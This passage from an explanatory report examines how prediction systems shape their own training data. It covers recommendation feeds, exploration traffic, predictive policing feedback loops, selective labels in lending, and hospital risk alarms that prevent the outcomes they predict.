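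Not everyone would call the feed based on explicit feedback an improvement. The researchers built this third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty available. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

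The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only one moment. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people discover some of the accounts they follow through algorithmic recommendations, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed.

More recent evidence from the same platform, now called X, is similar. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found more toxic, polarizing and political posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The algorithm increased right-leaning content for left-leaning users by more than 22% and reduced left-leaning content for right-leaning users by 17%. Both groups' feeds shifted to the right, which does not look like personalization. An outside audit can measure what a feed contains, but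 not how much of that comes from training on user feedback rather than from the company's other choices.

### Whether feeds change what people want

If a feed has created its users' tastes, replacing it might change what they look for. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested this on a TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users. From February through December 2023, the platform gave 1% of its users random posts instead of a personalized feed. Kalra studied 231,814 active Hindi-language users, including a comparison group, and focused on toxic posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority.

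The number of toxic posts people viewed in a month fell by 27% on average and by 49% among those who had previously seen the most, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the fewest. The personalized feed had therefore been showing some people many more toxic posts than others. But behaviour changed less than exposure did. Users with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and a later survey found no difference in political attitudes. Kalra concludes that people mostly act on tastes they already have and seek out what the feed no longer shows them.

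This is evidence against the idea that engagement data only reflect the algorithm's choices. It doesn't rule out that the feed helped form those tastes, because the participants had used the personalized version before the experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied people at an earlier stage. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party allegiance or people's feelings about the two parties.

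The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists and kept following them. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A platform that trains on follows would treat these follows as the users' own preferences, although its recommendations had influenced them. The two groups had originally chosen different settings, however, so other differences between them may also contribute. Gauthier and colleagues think lasting follows could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effects when it switched people to a chronological feed.

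Changing the ranking for a short time can also shift how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Northeastern University reported that feelings about the opposing party cooled by about two points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved up, and warmed by about as much when they were moved down. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a field experiment with 9,386 social media users and also found effects on polarization. Together, these experiments suggest that feeds can change opinions and feelings a little within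 weeks, but that people's tastes in content can be much harder to change.

### Exploration traffic

A platform has to show some of the items it would normally leave out in order to learn about them. Suppose a feed fills 100,000 slots a day for a group of similar users, all with cooking videos, and users like 10% of them. The model predicts that users would like 4% of the videos on each of ten other topics, so it never shows them. The prediction is right for nine of the topics, but users would like 15% of pottery videos. The company won't discover this by retraining the model on its own logs, however often it does so.

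Now the company sets aside 1% of the slots as exploration traffic and divides them at random among the ten topics, so each gets 100 slots a day. The pottery videos get about 15 likes and the other nine topics about four each, for a total of 51. Cooking videos would have got 100 likes in those 1,000 slots, so the company gets 49 fewer likes a day, or about 0.5% of its daily likes. After one day, pottery's 15 likes could still be luck. After a week, pottery has about 105 likes from 700 slots, while a topic as popular as cooking would have about 70, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap. By then the company has lost 343 likes. Each slot that later changes from cooking to pottery gains 0.05 likes on average, so the company makes up the loss after 6,860 slots, less than a tenth of a day's traffic.

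The company also has to choose the users at random. If it showed pottery videos only to people it expected to enjoy them, the 15% would describe those people and not the whole group.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset collected in this way on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. The researchers sampled 7,583 videos after filtering out advertisements and other spam. Whenever the system prepared a list of recommendations for one of the selected users, it had a fixed probability of replacing a random video in the list with a random one from the sample. Users did not know about the replacements. The experiment lasted about two weeks, and the dataset records 12 kinds of response, including likes and viewing time. The table compares the random part of the dataset with those of some earlier datasets.

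| Dataset | Users | Items | Random exposures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | Ratings on request |
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | Ratings on request |
| Open Bandit | No user IDs | 80 | 2,691,861 | Clicks |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 12 kinds |

KuaiRand's random exposures average about 156 per video and 43 per user, which is enough for a rough estimate of how people in general respond to a video. But they cover less than 0.6% of possible user-video pairs, so predicting one person's response to one video still requires a model. The 7,583 randomly shown videos are also a tiny fraction of the more than 32 million in the full dataset. Gao and colleagues dropped users who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which probably excludes many people who rarely open the app. They also kept the probability of an intervention secret for commercial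 reasons.

Random selection determines only what people see, and on Kuaishou they could still decide whether to respond. For Yahoo!R3 and Coat, researchers asked people to rate randomly selected items. This avoids the bias from people choosing what to rate, but a requested rating may differ from how someone would respond while scrolling.

Companies have found it hard to measure whether the benefits of exploration outweigh its downsides. They usually test changes with an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of the product. Su and colleagues at Google explain that this doesn't work well for exploration because, if the test group discovers a good video, the ordinary system can start recommending it to the comparison group as well. The test then measures the downsides of exploration but misses much of the benefit.

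They solved this by dividing both the users and the videos so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. The test version reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had received a certain number of positive responses. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached 10,000 positive responses in the test group than in the comparison group, and the increase was about the same at 10 million.

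In a separate four-week test, the researchers removed part of the catalogue for some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they removed more videos. They inferred that users are more satisfied in the long run when they can discover a wider range of videos. However, they measured satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers, so the measure could have biases of its own.

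The system filled the reserved slots with videos similar to what each person had watched before, rather than with random ones. This should annoy users less, but it gives a less representative picture of how people respond. Su and colleagues also tried adding random variation to the ranking scores, with more variation for videos whose appeal was uncertain. Over six weeks, positive responses to new videos rose by 1% to 3%, and the number of satisfied users also increased.

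In Kalra's experiment, people who received only random posts spent 35% less time on the platform.

### Adjusting for past recommendations

Krauth and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need random recommendations. Their method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), estimates how a person would rate an item if someone assigned it to them regardless of the system's estimate of their taste. In their account, past ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's current estimates of people's preferences. The company has those estimates, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was and weight the ratings accordingly in training.

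In simulations, this correction improved predictions more than earlier ones did, and it could also make recommendations more varied where the feedback loop had made them too similar. It can work even if the system never recommends the same item to a person twice. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting fails in that case, because an item the person has already seen has no chance of being recommended again.

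But CAFL can't supply information that nobody collected. If the film service had recommended only dramas, no set of weights could reveal which of the two people liked horror. For films a person hasn't seen, the method relies on a model of tastes to extrapolate from the ones they have seen.

It also assumes that earlier ratings influence later ones only through the recommendations. This would be false on a site like Music Lab, where people could see what others had downloaded. And it assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed, so its analysis of the data would be wrong if recommendations changed what people liked.

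A company could check the correction by using a small amount of exploration traffic to test whether the corrected model predicts responses to random items better than the uncorrected one. This would fairly test how well the model captures people's present tastes, but it would not show what those tastes would have been if people had never used the feed.

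## Police patrol forecasts and loan decisions, where only acted-on cases are recorded

A video app can easily show people a few random videos, but police can learn about places they normally ignore only by sending officers there, and lenders can learn about applicants they normally reject only by lending them money. Both therefore work mostly with selective labels, which are outcomes known only for the cases in which the system or its users chose to act. Police discover crime where they patrol, and lenders see repayment only from people they accepted. Courts have the same problem with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed the hearing or committed another crime.

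A lender knows whom it rejected and has their incomes and credit histories on file, but police have no list of unrecorded crimes. A district with few recorded crimes may have little crime or few patrols, just as a search result with no clicks may be irrelevant or unseen.

### How patrols drift away from the crime rate

Suppose a city has two districts and 100 patrols a day. A patrol discovers a crime with probability 0.6 in the first district and 0.5 in the second. Each day, the city divides the patrols in proportion to the crimes discovered in each district the day before. If patrols were proportional to the crime rates, the first district would get 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 54.5%, of them.

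On the first day, each district gets 50 patrols, which discover 30 crimes in the first district and 25 in the second. The first district's share of discovered crime is 30/55, or 54.5%, which matches its true share of crime. The next day, the first district gets 54.5 patrols, which discover 32.7 crimes on average, while the other 45.5 patrols discover 22.7 in the second. The first district's share of discovered crime rises to 59.0%, although the crime rates haven't changed.

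| Rounds | First district's share | Odds (first district's share ÷ second's) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 59.0% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 63.3% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 86.1% | 6.19 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 38.34 |

If s is the first district's share of patrols, the odds after the next round are

(0.6 × s) / (0.5 × (1 − s)) = 1.2 × s / (1 − s)

Each round multiplies the odds by 1.2, the ratio of the two crime rates. The patrol numbers already reflect the difference in crime, so adding the new discoveries counts it again.

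If the districts had equal crime rates, the initial split of patrols would persist. A city that began with 70% of its patrols in one district would keep finding 70% of its crime there, and the records would seem to justify that split.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest sellers of crime-forecasting software. It borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks and assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more crime nearby:

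predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × time since each past crime)

Here μ is an area's background rate, θ controls how much each past crime adds, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. The formula uses only recorded incidents, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

To check the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But in 2010, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of neighbourhoods as in areas outside them. Most residents of these neighbourhoods were non-white and had low incomes.

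The researchers then generated a forecast for every day of 2011. The algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Targeted policing would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. This result doesn't depend on a feedback loop, because the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records.

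Lum and Isaac simulated a feedback loop by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and feeding those crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest of the city became wider than in a run without the extra crimes.

One objection is that the survey-based estimates place drug use at people's homes, while they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, Lum's organization at the time, replies that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that the loop would occur even if the estimates were wrong. That is true, but the loop depends on the 20% increase, which the researchers assumed and did not measure.

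### The urn model and its correction

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for a district. Every day, the city draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the city adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of the red district's share of crime.

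If the crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. The system therefore does not converge on an equal split of patrols between the districts. If the rates differ at all, even 10% against 11%, then with probability 1 the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with Oakland data. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, so old records gradually lost influence. Patrols that matched the crime rates would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first district, but in the simulations that share moved towards 100%.

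Their correction discards some discoveries before they enter the data. Suppose the city sends 90% of its patrols to one district and 10% to another, and half the patrols in each district discover a crime. Out of 100 patrols, the first district's 90 produce 45 discoveries and the second's 10 produce five. The city then discards 90% of the first district's discoveries and 10% of the second's, which leaves 4.5 from each on average. The remaining data correctly show that the two districts have the same crime rate.

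Discarding some records is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, which would reweight the records instead. A police force can apply either method to the data without changing the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested the discarding method on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. With the correction, patrol shares fluctuated around the correct value, still with a lot of noise, instead of varying wildly between runs.

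The correction assumes that patrols discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search more people in one district than in another with the same crime rate, each patrol in the first district will discover more crime, and the corrected data will still overstate crime there. Like inverse propensity weighting, the method also can't correct for missing data from places that patrols never visit.

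Real crime patterns also change over time, which can interrupt the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems with crime data from Baltimore. Racial inequality in their effects increased in most scenarios, but it could subside when reported crime shifted to other neighbourhoods and then grow again.

### Crimes that residents report

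Police databases also include crimes that residents report, and a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the two-district example, suppose residents report 60 crimes a day in the first district and 50 in the second, and the city counts reports and discoveries equally. The first district's share of patrols then settles at 56.8%, close to the correct 54.5%. If residents report only six crimes a day in the first district and five in the second, it settles at 72.6%.

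Reports therefore weaken the loop considerably, but Ensign and colleagues proved that in their model reports don't eliminate it as long as discoveries count and crime rates differ. Their remedy is to discard discoveries as before and adjust the weight of the reports separately, since patrols don't determine which crimes residents report.

This calculation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives a counterexample from Kensington. Middle-class residents were likely to report crimes, and police usually recorded them. But police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. A model that uses only residents' reports may avoid the patrol loop and still misjudge which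 places have the most crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on whether forecasts change who gets arrested comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether an algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and officers didn't know which. The algorithm was the type that Lum and Isaac later tested, but it used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles instead of drug arrests.

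Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed the arrests on 510 test days and found no significant difference in their ethnic make-up between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, for instance, Black people made up 66% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests in each division didn't differ significantly either. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

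Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled in all three divisions. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third. The North Hollywood count for algorithm days includes an adjustment because there were fewer of those days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analysts' boxes | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm's boxes |
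|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The trial could have detected a large shift in who was arrested across a division, but it was much less likely to detect one inside the boxes, where only about 6% of arrests on algorithm days took place. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests inside the boxes was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. With so few arrests, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a real difference of that size.

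The study also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it would have missed any bias both shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, or whether stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest increased. Arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

The trial also wasn't suited to finding a feedback loop that builds up over months. The two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, so both relied on the same crime history. If patrols had gradually distorted that history, both kinds would have been affected. And since the algorithm didn't learn from arrests, we can learn little from the trial about a system that does. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests, personal information or crimes that officers have discretion over.

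### Forecasting tools in 2025 and 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and was winding down in 2024, according to slides from the National Academies, but other forecasting tools remain in use. SoundThinking (2025), a US police-technology company, reported that the number of customers for its patrol-planning tool, ResourceRouter, more than doubled in 2024. The police department in Worcester, Massachusetts, uses the tool.

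According to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions*, the tool forecasts serious crimes that residents typically report, such as robbery and car theft. It leaves out arrests and minor offences because police presence can affect how many get recorded. It also limits how long officers patrol a place and how often it sends them back. These choices address the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated, but they don't correct for communities that report less crime.

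Other US programs single out individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag vehicles for stops. Techdirt reported in September 2026, citing the news site 404 Media, that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they search, so training such a system on the results of the stops it prompted would again create selective labels.

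Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces had used prediction tools. Of these, 32 had used tools that assess places and 11 tools that assess individuals. Amnesty wants the government to ban them. It cites large racial disparities in areas that use the tools, such as the West Midlands, where police in 2024 stopped and searched 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people. These figures alone don't show how much the forecasts contributed, since police can stop people unequally without any software. On 25 November 2026, the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into how police use new technology and whether it delivers the intended benefits.

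### Applicants the lender turned down

The cleanest test for a lender is to accept a few applicants at random, including some the model would reject. The German lender Kreditech had such data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 59,593 applications for small consumer loans, of which the lender accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047. The other 1,967 applicants received loans without any scoring, and their default rate was 1.7 times that of the accepted applicants.

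If 10% of accepted applicants default, the rate among the unscored group would be 17%. If the lender would normally have accepted the same proportion of this group as of its other applicants, about 32% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The scoring model was clearly useful, but about two-thirds of the people it rejected would have repaid. The test would also lead to about 170 defaults per 1,000 loans instead of 100, and each one would cost the lender money and leave a borrower in trouble.

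Many lenders instead use reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved. In one version, a model trained on accepted applicants predicts whether rejected ones would have repaid, and the lender adds some of these predictions to the training data as if they were real outcomes. This can repeat the model's mistakes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that even an improved version had only modest potential. Correcting how lenders evaluate a model was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

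Lenders can also learn from disagreements between their own staff, an approach that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops. Suppose two loan officers each see 100 similar applicants, assigned more or less at random. The strict officer accepts 60, of whom six default, and the lenient one accepts 80, of whom 12 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the six additional defaults, a rate of 30%. Lenders can't use this comparison to estimate the default rate among the 20 applicants whom both officers would reject.

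De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, weighting can't help if every loan officer rejects a certain kind of applicant. They propose using experts' consistent judgements to fill in some of the missing outcomes, but this helps only if those judgements are correct.

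Repeated retraining can make the problem much worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a model that has a single adjustable number. Raising the number increases the predicted chance of repayment for one type of applicant and lowers it equally for the other. In their example, everyone would repay, but the model starts out accepting only the first type, who make up 10% of applicants. Because they all repay, retraining raises the number to its maximum. The model then gives the other 90% the lowest predicted chance of repayment it can.

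They propose using real outcomes for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate for rejected ones, based on a range of plausible repayment rates. In lending simulations, this produced results close to those of retraining with everyone's outcomes. They also prove a limit on how far one round of this retraining can differ from retraining on complete data. The limit is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the range. A lender that knows nothing about the applicants it rejects must allow for any repayment rate from 0% to 100%, which makes the limit much looser.

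## Hospital risk alarms that prevent the outcomes they predict

Unlike a lender, a hospital records what happens to everyone its model assesses, but the model's predictions can change what happens. If the model warns staff that a patient is in danger and they treat the patient in time, the hospital records a good outcome for someone who showed signs of a bad one, and it collects more of these records the better the alarm works.

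### How a successful alarm erases its own evidence

Suppose a model predicts which patients on a ward will deteriorate, and staff get an alarm when the predicted risk is above 30%. The alarm flags 100 patients with similar test results, of whom 40 would deteriorate without it. Early treatment prevents 25 of these cases, so the records show only 15. A model retrained on these records predicts a 15% risk for similar patients, so staff get no alarm for the next 100, and 40 of them deteriorate.

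The 15% figure is correct for patients whose doctors receive an alarm and act on it. But to decide whether to send an alarm, the hospital needs the risk without one, which is 40%. Once the alarm is in use, ordinary records no longer contain that number.

If the hospital always retrained only on the latest records, the alarm would return after the 40 deteriorations and disappear again after the next successful round. The model would never reach performative stability, the point at which retraining on data it has influenced leaves it unchanged.

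*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "label inversion" for a change in the recorded outcome caused by a model. For example, a correct alarm that leads doctors to save a patient looks like a mistake in the data. A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, the patient may die, and the record will seem to confirm the prediction.

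### Simulations of retraining in intensive care

Researchers have mostly studied these loops by changing some outcomes in old patient records, as if staff had acted on a model's predictions. Adam, Chang and colleagues did this for self-confirming false alarms in the 2020 paper and in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Vaid and colleagues mainly studied alarms that prevent deaths. All three papers used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

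| Study | Records | Models | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues (2020) | 31,269 intensive-care patients | Logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost | Yearly, up to 2019 |
| Adam and colleagues (2022) | About 31,000 intensive-care patients | Neural networks with up to four hidden layers | Yearly, up to 2019 |
| Vaid and colleagues | 130,000 patients, including some from five Mount Sinai facilities in New York | LASSO (a linear model), XGBoost | After each of ten equal periods |

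A common measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

Vaid and colleagues set their model to flag 90% of the patients who would die. In the mildest scenario, only 5% of its correct warnings saved a life. After one retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 in a simulation where the model had no effect on care. Its specificity was 27% instead of 44%, so it would have falsely flagged 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. Performance fell for one or two rounds of retraining and then levelled off. In the version published in 2023, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's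 *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

This is a large effect for so few saved lives, and the saved lives may not account for all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged died because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, it flags 90 of them, and saving 5% of those changes four or five records. It correctly leaves 396 of the other 900 unflagged, and the 1% of them who die from neglect change about four more. The model's specificity also fluctuated widely between periods, so a comparison after a single round is unreliable.

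A model can also damage the training data for other models. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues used a Mount Sinai model to warn about acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. The training data for a later mortality model contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. A hospital can therefore have this problem even if it never retrains the model that gives the warnings.

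In the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues, yearly updates improved a model as long as its predictions had no effect on patients. When the predictions did affect patients, creating a feedback loop, the updated model did worse than one left unchanged since 1997. When doctors always followed the model, its false alarm rate kept rising. In one test the AUC stayed stable while this happened, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking barely changed.

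Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case, and it is an extreme one. About 10% of their patients died, and the models started with a false-positive rate of 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die in any case, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If each of those false alarms led to a death, the hospital would have 280 deaths instead of 100, and staff would surely notice the increase. False alarms increased more slowly in simulations where doctors only sometimes followed the model.

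The 2022 paper found that larger neural networks could deteriorate faster because they fit the corrupted outcomes more closely. Frequent updates were especially harmful when developers discarded old data, but made little difference when they kept it. Adam and colleagues left prevented outcomes out of this study because they considered them a different phenomenon that needs other methods, so a hospital can't use its results to estimate how quickly a successful alarm would remove the evidence for its own predictions.

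### A working alarm in Toronto

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci et al., 2025) examines CHARTwatch, an alarm that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards would deteriorate. The researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians and reviewing charts, to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome it predicted.

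Their results best fit a rate of about 10%, compared with 62.5% (25 out of 40) in the example above. When Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining with values based on the hospital's experience, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger fall with only 5% of warnings working, which suggests that the damage depends heavily on the model and on how researchers simulate the loop.

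The Toronto study is closer to real practice than the earlier ones, but it covers one hospital and 100 alerts. The 10% is an estimate, because nobody can directly observe whether a patient would have deteriorated without an alert. The retraining was still simulated, to help the hospital decide whether to retrain.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even without retraining, a model's accuracy after launch is a poor guide to whether it helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they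 no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20% without it. At first, everyone gets radiotherapy. If a hospital then uses a model's predictions to withhold it from patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival rate falls from 40% to 20%. Yet if the two groups are equally large, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the gap between their survival rates has widened.

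Conversely, a good alarm's AUC can fall when it is used on the ward, because successful treatment brings the flagged patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would be removing a tool that helped patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results about AUC for a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Real treatment policies are more complicated, but the example is enough to show that good predictions after launch don't prove that a model is safe.

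### What drift tests can detect

Hospitals can't stop updating their models, because patients and medical practice change. These changes are a form of drift, which is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) replicated commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on hospital records. Over a decade, one model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is little better than guessing. ACP Internist reports that one hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts temporarily during the first wave of COVID-19.

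The quickest check is to compare the inputs, since the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The population stability index does this by sorting patients into groups and comparing each group's old and new share:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 40% of patients used to be under 50, 40% were between 50 and 70, and 20% were older. Now the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The youngest group contributes (0.2 − 0.4) × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.139, the middle group 0, and the oldest (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.139. The total is 0.28. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift and anything below 0.1 is minor.

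If the same kinds of patients keep arriving, the index stays at zero, even when the alarm has cut deteriorations among flagged patients from 40 to 15. The index would rise if the inputs included measurements taken after treatment, such as blood pressure, but it couldn't show why those measurements had changed.

A second check is calibration, or how well predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Staff group patients with similar predictions and compare the average prediction with the share who deteriorated. Here the model predicted 40% and the records show 15%, a gap too large to be chance. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, either it changed no treatment decisions or the changes had no effect on outcomes. Poor calibration after launch can therefore be a sign that the model is helping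 patients.

The third check compares flagged with unflagged patients. Suppose 5% of unflagged patients deteriorated both before and after the launch. A general change, such as a milder flu season, should have lowered the rate in both groups, so the alarm becomes a more likely explanation. However, the hospital may have introduced a new drug at the same time and given it only to the sickest patients. The two explanations produce exactly the same records:

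| What happened | Flagged patients: predicted | Flagged patients: recorded | Unflagged patients: predicted | Unflagged patients: recorded | Flagged patients' risk without the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm led to early treatment | 40% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| A new drug worked and the alarm made no difference | 40% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

If the drug is responsible, the hospital should retrain the model, because the risk really has fallen. If the alarm is responsible, retraining would remove useful warnings. Data from more patients would not help the hospital tell these cases apart, just as more clicks can't separate the effect of position from that of relevance when a ranking never changes.

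Self-confirming false alarms are also hard to detect because the change in outcomes agrees with the model's predictions, so the model can appear to be improving. Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether, after launch, the model flagged an unusually high share of the patients who had the outcome. A high share could be a warning sign, but it might also mean that new patients happen to be easier to predict.

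### Recovering the risk without an alarm

Hospitals can start by logging who saw each alarm, what they did and when. If nobody saw the alarm, or staff had already started treatment, the alarm probably didn't change the outcome. In the Toronto survey, clinicians answered "expected" for 36 alerts, "agree" for 30 and "disagree" for 34. Their agreement with the prediction was associated with what they did next.

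In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues warn that clinicians' opinions are no longer reliable once they have seen a prediction. They propose recording opinions just before and just after the prediction is shown. To limit the disruption, they would do this only for a random sample of patients. In the ward example, 85 flagged patients did not deteriorate, and even a perfect log could not identify which 25 of them would have deteriorated without treatment.

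Another option is to leave treated patients out of the training data. In both papers by Adam and colleagues, dropping every flagged patient was the most effective practical remedy for self-confirming false alarms. But the hospital then learns almost nothing new about the patients at highest risk, so it has to rely on records from before the launch, which go out of date. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, and also tried adding a field that marked them, but neither method fully restored specificity.

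Colacci and colleagues removed only the flagged patients who had no event, and found that this may help. But this rule can create a new bias. In the example, it would leave 15 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated, so the apparent risk in the new records would be 100%. Enough older records would dilute this error, but the rule needs testing before a hospital relies on it.

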